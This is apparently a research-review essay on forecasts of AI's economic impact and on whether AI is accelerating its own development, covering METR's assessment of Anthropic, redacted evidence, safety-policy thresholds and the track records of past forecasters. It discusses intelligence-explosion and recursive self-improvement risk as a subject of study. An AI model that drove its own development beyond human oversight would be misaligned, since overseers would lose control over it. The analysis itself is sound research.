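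The other half is disagreement, and very little of it seems to follow professional lines. Two economists typically differ from each other much more than the average economist differs from the average computer scientist. A quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. On AI progress in general, one expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

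### What economists and AI experts expect from the economy

Some of this disagreement may be about what AI will be able to do, and some about how those abilities would affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by researchers at the Chicago Fed, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

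Respondents forecast the US economy first without assuming any AI scenario, then assuming that AI reaches the slow, moderate or rapid scenario by 2030. Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, so most of them expected substantial progress. Yet their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, which is close to the recent average, though higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison.

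Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, below the US average of 4% from 1951 to 1973. AI experts expected 5.3%. The median economist gave growth of 7% or more a one-in-ten chance, so growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues looked for signs of in interest rates, is far outside what most economists consider plausible.

Economists expected larger effects on work. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI and the rest mainly to an ageing population. AI's part would be equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs.

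LEAP used a shortened version of this survey in February 2026, which allows a comparison by profession. The table gives median answers. The last column shows the range that contains the middle half of forecasts for growth if progress is rapid.

| Group | Given to rapid scenario | Growth in late 2040s | Growth if progress is rapid | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1–5.6% |
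| Computer scientists | 15% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.8–10.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 23% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.7–11.1% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.5–5.1% |
| Public | 20% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.5–7.8% |

Computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than economists did, although technologists are commonly seen as the optimists about AI. But they expected rapid progress to increase growth more if it happened. A quarter of the industry and policy experts expected growth of at least 11% a year in that case, enough to double the economy in less than seven years. Profession therefore seems to affect forecasts about the effects of very capable AI, although the ranges overlap a good deal. This difference is hard to see in the professions' overall growth forecasts because every group gives the rapid scenario a fairly low chance.

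Disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress can matter more than disagreement about its odds. In a hypothetical example, two people agree that growth will be 2.5% without rapid progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their average forecasts are 2.65% and 3.1%. If both instead give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3.5% and the other 10%, their forecasts are 2.7% and 4%, almost three times as far apart.

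Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the survey, contradicting the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that forecasters disagree mainly about capabilities. Whether AI progress is rapid accounted for less than 5% of the variance in experts' growth forecasts for the late 2040s. The rest was within the scenarios for AI progress, with individual uncertainty making up 69% of the total variance and disagreement between experts 26%. For forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within the scenarios made up just over half of the total variance.

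This is good evidence that agreeing about AI in 2030 would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved. It is weaker evidence that the remaining disagreement is about AI's effects. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two people who agree about 2030 can still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045. Karger and colleagues' method counts that as disagreement within a scenario, along with different expectations about immigration, wars and recessions. Later capabilities have much less time to affect the forecasts for growth up to 2030, and there too the scenario explained only about 5% of the variance. But 2030 is so close that even very capable AI might have little time to change the economy.

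Later answers from LEAP are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert forecast for growth in 2050 is 5% in advanced economies, more than double the recent rate, and about 6% in developing economies, no faster than in the 2000s. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

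### How fast AI will spread

Economists who expected impressive AI to bring only modest growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One LEAP panelist compared the economy to world shipping. If ships became much faster and more numerous, the Suez and Panama canals would hold up more trade, and the economy may have thousands of similar unnoticed bottlenecks.

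Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, also co-wrote the LEAP report. He and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. The last step depends on how fast people can change their habits, workplaces and laws, and better models do little to speed up those changes. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people rightly insist on testing first. They think AI could transform the economy, but over decades.

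LEAP's health forecasts partly fit this view. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting care. But the median expert expected 500,000 deaths a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. A difference that large implies substantial diffusion within 25 years.

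There are also reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and move machines, but a company that already pays for an AI service can use a better model on the day it comes out. The need to reorganise may also shrink as models improve. People still have to divide up the work for today's models and check the results, but a system that met LEAP's definition of AGI could take over a remote employee's tasks using the same email and documents. Companies that refuse to change may lose business to new ones that start with AI. And if AI automates research as well as production, each could speed up the other, which is how some economic models produce explosive growth.

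Forecasts for driverless taxis depend heavily on whether early growth continues. In late 2024 they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median LEAP expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. Doubling every year for six years would bring the share to about 17%, so the experts' forecast implies slightly faster growth. Five doublings would bring it to about 9%, close to the superforecasters' figure. The two groups therefore differ by little more than one doubling over six years. Optimists on the panel pointed out that Waymo, the largest US operator, was more than doubling every year. Sceptics answered that the service has to be carefully adapted to each city, and that success in Phoenix doesn't transfer easily to Boston.

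Data on AI use in 2026 partly support each side. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

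People have therefore been very quick to try AI, which most of them first encountered in late 2022, but much slower to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this pattern. But the same pattern would appear if organisations were willing to change quickly and the models weren't yet good enough to make it worthwhile. The usage figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Epoch AI's November 2026 test is more informative because Epoch has few of the usual obstacles to adopting AI. Its staff study AI for a living, and no regulator stops them from delegating a chart or a research plan. Yet no model met Epoch's standard for employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch couldn't simply have had the models check each other.

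At Epoch, at least, the main obstacle to adoption was the models' limited abilities. If that is true of most offices, slow adoption so far is poor evidence that adoption would stay slow once models improved. But a small research group can give models a task such as making charts as soon as they are good enough at it, while a hospital or a bank has to move more slowly. Epoch's experience is therefore a better guide to how AI companies will use new models than to how the rest of the economy will.

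## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, and AI research is the job the company would most like to hand over. If the model helps the company build the next one sooner, capabilities could rise quickly even while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to use the previous version.

### The feedback loop

The argument has four steps:

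1. A company trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work.
2. With the model's help, the researchers find better ways to train models, and find them faster.
3. The next model is better, or arrives sooner, than it would have otherwise.
4. That model can do a larger part of the research, and the cycle starts again.

If the loop in which AI helps build better AI keeps speeding up without needing people, researchers call the result an intelligence explosion. But the loop can also fade, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder.

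Suppose that a company takes 12 months to develop a generation of models, and that each generation doubles the speed of research. What happens next depends on how much more research each generation needs than the one before:

| Research needed, compared with the previous generation | Months for the next three generations | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9, 7 and 5 | Speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12, 12 and 12 | Stays the same |
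| 3 times as much | 18, 27 and 41 | Slows down |

If 1.5 is right, the arithmetic fits infinitely many generations into four years. That can't happen, so something else, such as the supply of chips, would have to end the acceleration. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In a note published by METR in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new economic model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

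### What could hold it back

Faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. A project might need four weeks of thinking and coding and six weeks of running experiments. An AI that does the thinking and coding ten times faster would cut the total from 10 weeks to 6.4, making the project only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take six weeks.

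This example assumes that the researchers run the same experiments as before. With more labour, they might design smaller experiments that predict the results of big ones, catch bugs before a run starts, or stop a failing run early. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour and computing power matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is whether the right answer is nearer 1.6 or 3.2.

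Training time is a separate limit on how much AI can speed up its own development. A large training run can take months, and developers eventually have to wait for one because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

Research judgment could also become the bottleneck. A lab that can test ten times as many ideas gains little if most of the extra ideas are bad. Judgment would matter less if Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks.

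### Why this question separates short forecasts from long ones

A system that is ten years away at the present pace of progress would arrive in five years if the pace doubled next month and then stayed there, and in three if the pace rose steadily, doubling every year. People who agree on what today's models can do, and on how much is still missing, can therefore give dates that are seven years apart. The gap is larger for more distant goals. Something 50 years away at the present pace would take just over five years if the pace doubled every year.

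The loop also makes single dates misleading. A forecaster might think the loop is equally likely to bring AGI by 2029 or to fade, delaying AGI until after 2050. Any date in between would then be a valid median, even though she thinks AGI is least likely to arrive in those years.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI speeding up its own development. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics (three professors, one postdoc and five PhD students). The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

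Seventeen participants described much the same early stages, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One professor expected that at the last of these stages people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. Participants disagreed about what would happen after autonomous AI developers arrived, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

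The way Field and colleagues found their participants limits what the interviews can show. They invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. Seven came from searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from relevant conference workshops, and ten from personal connections and recommendations, some made through a training programme in AI safety. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But people who publish on a subject, or whose friends recommend them as having thought hard about it, are more likely than others to find it important.

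The split between company researchers and academics is more interesting because everyone involved had thought about the subject, but it is weak evidence that the two professions differ. If, for example, eight of the 11 current and former company researchers and three of the nine academics had expected an explosion, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in ten. These academics may also be more sceptical than their colleagues, because the literature search deliberately included critics of the idea.

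Participants also discussed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for keeping them internal were the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. As a reason for release, a start-up founder pointed out that the labs have to raise billions every year and need revenue to show investors.

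### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The interviews took place just before progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much of that acceleration came from AI. Anthropic had invited METR to look at its internal data, and a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

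METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training, and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows METR's estimates, and the last column shows AI's own contribution, calculated using METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

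| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier | AI's contribution, if 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 1.7 times (1.2 to 2.4) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.3) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.1 to 2.3 times |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

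The last column treats speed-ups as factors that multiply, so 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty can also move the estimate to anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

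Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust the Anthropic-only figure more. A company that was behind can also improve faster than the frontier while it catches up, and Anthropic improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025.

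METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. It called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Staff gave differing accounts in the interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

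Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the limits described above, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in research work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

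Capabilities improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total from two units to four. If algorithms had been contributing two thirds of all progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

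Finding algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights the two equally, finding algorithms two to three times as fast without more computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and a company has to keep adding labour to maintain the higher pace. Ten times the labour here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than hiring nine more people per researcher, because a larger team would have to coordinate.

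The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how much faster overall progress has become. If it is only 1.4 times as fast, which is the figure for all developers, algorithmic progress has to be 1.8 times as fast and labour about 3.2 times as fast. Researchers who can't easily substitute labour for experiments would need far more labour than the Cobb-Douglas model implies, and in the strict example of the ten-week project, no amount of labour would double the pace. That would be a reason to doubt either the example or METR's estimate.

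Direct evidence on labour is poor. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this closely matches the estimate of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and had warned in May that earlier research showed it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. People in other surveys report much smaller gains. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The post *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

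Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of research output. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argued that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled. In a simple version of the reasoning, coding accounts for a third of the value of research work and the other parts stay the same, so eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, or two. Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when an AI writes it, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

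### The AI Futures Project's revision

METR's assessment most affected the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, roughly five months ahead of that scenario. The group had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even in its most aggressive model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

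The group's main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. In August Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, saw a 50% chance of it before 2029. Now all of the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They reached this view by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
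|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research ability continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up from each further ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automation continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

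They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median LEAP expert gave only about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, even though LEAP's definition was less demanding. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, months before METR's assessment, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from what the two groups believe about the feedback loop.

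The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use information from or about Anthropic, and several use the same estimate of its recent pace. An error in that estimate would shift all the results that rely on it. The earliest date also comes from a part of the model that Lifland and colleagues recently thought very unlikely. They kept only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, which are the ones where automation was unusually powerful from the start. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

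When a measurement differs from a forecast, either could be wrong. Suppose someone believed there was a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise that person's probability only to about 14%. If METR would report a speed-up that hadn't happened just 2% of the time, the probability should rise to about 63%. How much the report should change someone's view therefore depends on how reliable METR's estimate is, and METR itself says that 1.3 times wouldn't be surprising. At that pace, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, well within what the group's models had allowed for.

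In defence of the revision, the 4% came from a model that its authors may never have trusted much. They are looking for reasons why it was wrong, but say they have reached no strong conclusions. They also warn that they published quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main result.

Other people who follow the subject closely changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already expected something like METR's result, made only minor changes, and was more surprised that so many others were surprised. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. This makes the assessment more credible, since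 evaluators biased towards their own expectations would have reported a smaller number.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can accept every figure METR published and still doubt that an explosion is near. One reason is that progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. If one new method could speed up progress, another might explain part of the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025. The arrival of reasoning models is a poor explanation, because it happened during METR's baseline period and so raised the earlier rate too.

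A one-off jump would also look like acceleration at first. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one big step, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The unreleased models count against this reading because they continue the faster trend, but outsiders can't test them.

More fundamentally, scores on well-specified tasks may not measure the skills AI would need to speed up its own development. In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weaker on the new tasks that call for judgment. For example, Newsroom America reports that the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

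These results don't contradict Anthropic's assessment, which found a doubling only on well-specified tasks. If AI research consists mostly of such tasks, AI can keep speeding up its own development for a long time before poor judgment stops it. If the rest of the research requires judgment that is improving more slowly, people will spend more and more of their time on that part, and their pace will limit progress. The update shows that models are weak at judgment now, but it gives little information about how fast they are improving, because METR had only just added the new tasks.

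Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that a transformation within a few years would be the largest and fastest in human history, so predicting one requires exceptionally strong evidence. But Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They give reasons to expect slower self-improvement and more gradual effects, without disputing that AI will increasingly build AI. On this view, the camps disagree about numbers that someone could in principle measure.

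### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't currently check the most important of those numbers. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to rely on METR's judgment, especially for the 80% figure, and METR itself said they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

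Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the information was also commercially sensitive. The safety reason is partly persuasive, because people who fear an intelligence explosion shouldn't want every company to know how to start one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

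Earlier, in its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public sentence would probably have pictured something well short of a doubling, although the sentence wasn't false.

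The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has.

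Secrecy like this can keep groups in disagreement even if they all reason well. An Anthropic researcher who has watched a new model speed up experiments *should* expect faster progress than a professor who has seen only the released models. If the researcher publishes the conclusion without the evidence, the professor's view will move closer only as far as the professor trusts the researcher. METR's role is to provide a judgment that outsiders have more reason to trust, and METR persuaded the AI Futures Project. Readers who already doubted such estimates can reasonably change their views less, since they can't check whether the hidden evidence would resolve their objections.

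Full disclosure wouldn't end the disagreement, however. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team wasn't unanimous after seeing it. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Such disagreement among the people with the best access suggests that some of the necessary measurements don't exist yet.

### What would settle the matter

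The easiest test is to wait for more models. On an index that normally rises 14 points a year, a doubled pace would add seven extra points in six months. That is more than twice the three-point difference between Epoch's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, so ordinary refitting of the index is unlikely to hide it. If the faster pace lasts through several more generations, a one-off jump becomes an unlikely explanation. The test would be more convincing if it used new tasks that developers couldn't have tuned their models to, and dated each model from when it became available inside the company.

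A continued fast pace still wouldn't show that AI was the cause. A company could test this by giving its newest internal model to some research teams, chosen at random, and comparing their achievements over a few months with those of teams without it. Smaller trials have become difficult to run. Using data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial, begun in August 2025, gave unreliable results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of those who gain the most. Lower pay also changed who took part, and it was hard to time people who ran several AI agents at once.

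Comparing teams that use the newest model with teams that use the previous one would avoid the main problem that Becker and colleagues describe, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would measure only the gain from one generation to the next, but the feedback loop depends on that gain. Withholding its best tool from half of its teams would be a real sacrifice for the company, and the teams would need to keep their results from each other, which is difficult inside one organisation.

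Separate measurements could test each limit. A company could give teams with the same AI agents different amounts of computing power. If teams with twice as much make nearly twice as much progress, experiments are the bottleneck and faster labour will add little. To measure diminishing returns, the company could track how much research, by people and AI together, it takes to halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. If that amount grows more slowly than AI's contribution to research, the feedback loop is strengthening. To compare the judgment of people and models, experts could rate research proposals without knowing who or what wrote them, then see which proposals worked.

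Outsiders can do some of this without the companies' help. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing for METR, checked public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. The records for algorithms are the most relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development, but companies no longer publish many of their best ones. The same assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably help more to explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes everyone's models. If those companies had also doubled their pace internally, Anthropic's figure would seem much less likely to be an artefact of its slow 2025.

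## Whose forecasts have been accurate

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but enough shorter-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates to compare the groups. Academics and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities, while company leaders have usually predicted dates that were too early. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and economic growth have been more accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

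From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They finished about a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

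| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both gave probabilities that were too low for all four results, and the superforecasters' were lower every time. How badly the forecasts missed depends on how closely the results are linked. If they were independent, the experts' figures would imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening. But a better language model makes each of them more likely, and if they always happened together, the chance could be as high as 8.6%. Four related questions are too few to show whether the experts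 misjudged AI badly or were fairly unlucky.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect more from technology, which made their forecasts more accurate when progress was fast but less accurate when it was slow.

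Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend line. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' first survey, had cited a study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It suggested that AI experts might do better by using the regular trends in their field.

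The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters showed no clear tendency to be more or less worried about long-run risks than the others.

### AI researchers' surveys

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys of researchers against what AI could do by early 2023. Both surveys asked about the same 32 milestones. The 2016 respondents looked very accurate. AI had reached six milestones later than their median forecast and six earlier, and they had correctly forecast that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

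The 2022 respondents did much worse, despite having six more years of evidence. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecast and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though the respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to take until 2027 to play poker at a championship level, which it had already done in 2019.

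Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought hard about the questions and gave a delay that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, even though AI was improving quickly. Someone who always says "in about seven years" would have been right about history essays in 2016 and wrong in 2022, without having known more in 2016. Luck therefore probably explains much of the 2016 respondents' success, and nobody could have seen this from the 2016 results alone.

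AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. However, the site may have asked harder questions about AI.

### The mathematics miss

The largest error in any of these surveys was about mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and by 2022 the median had moved to 2037. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey included a harder task, solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast for that was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with results. Todd is a writer and LEAP panelist.

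AI first solved a Millennium problem, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast date. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

LEAP's experts came closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and a 10% chance by 2027. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. These forecasters misjudged AI's mathematical ability in general, because by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems as well. A Millennium problem alone wouldn't have shown this, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

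Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but it may be larger in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

A few people predicted this sort of progress, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

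### LEAP against results

LEAP began in mid-2025, so only its shortest-range forecasts can be compared with results. These are the clearest cases:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Under 32% (most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
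| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
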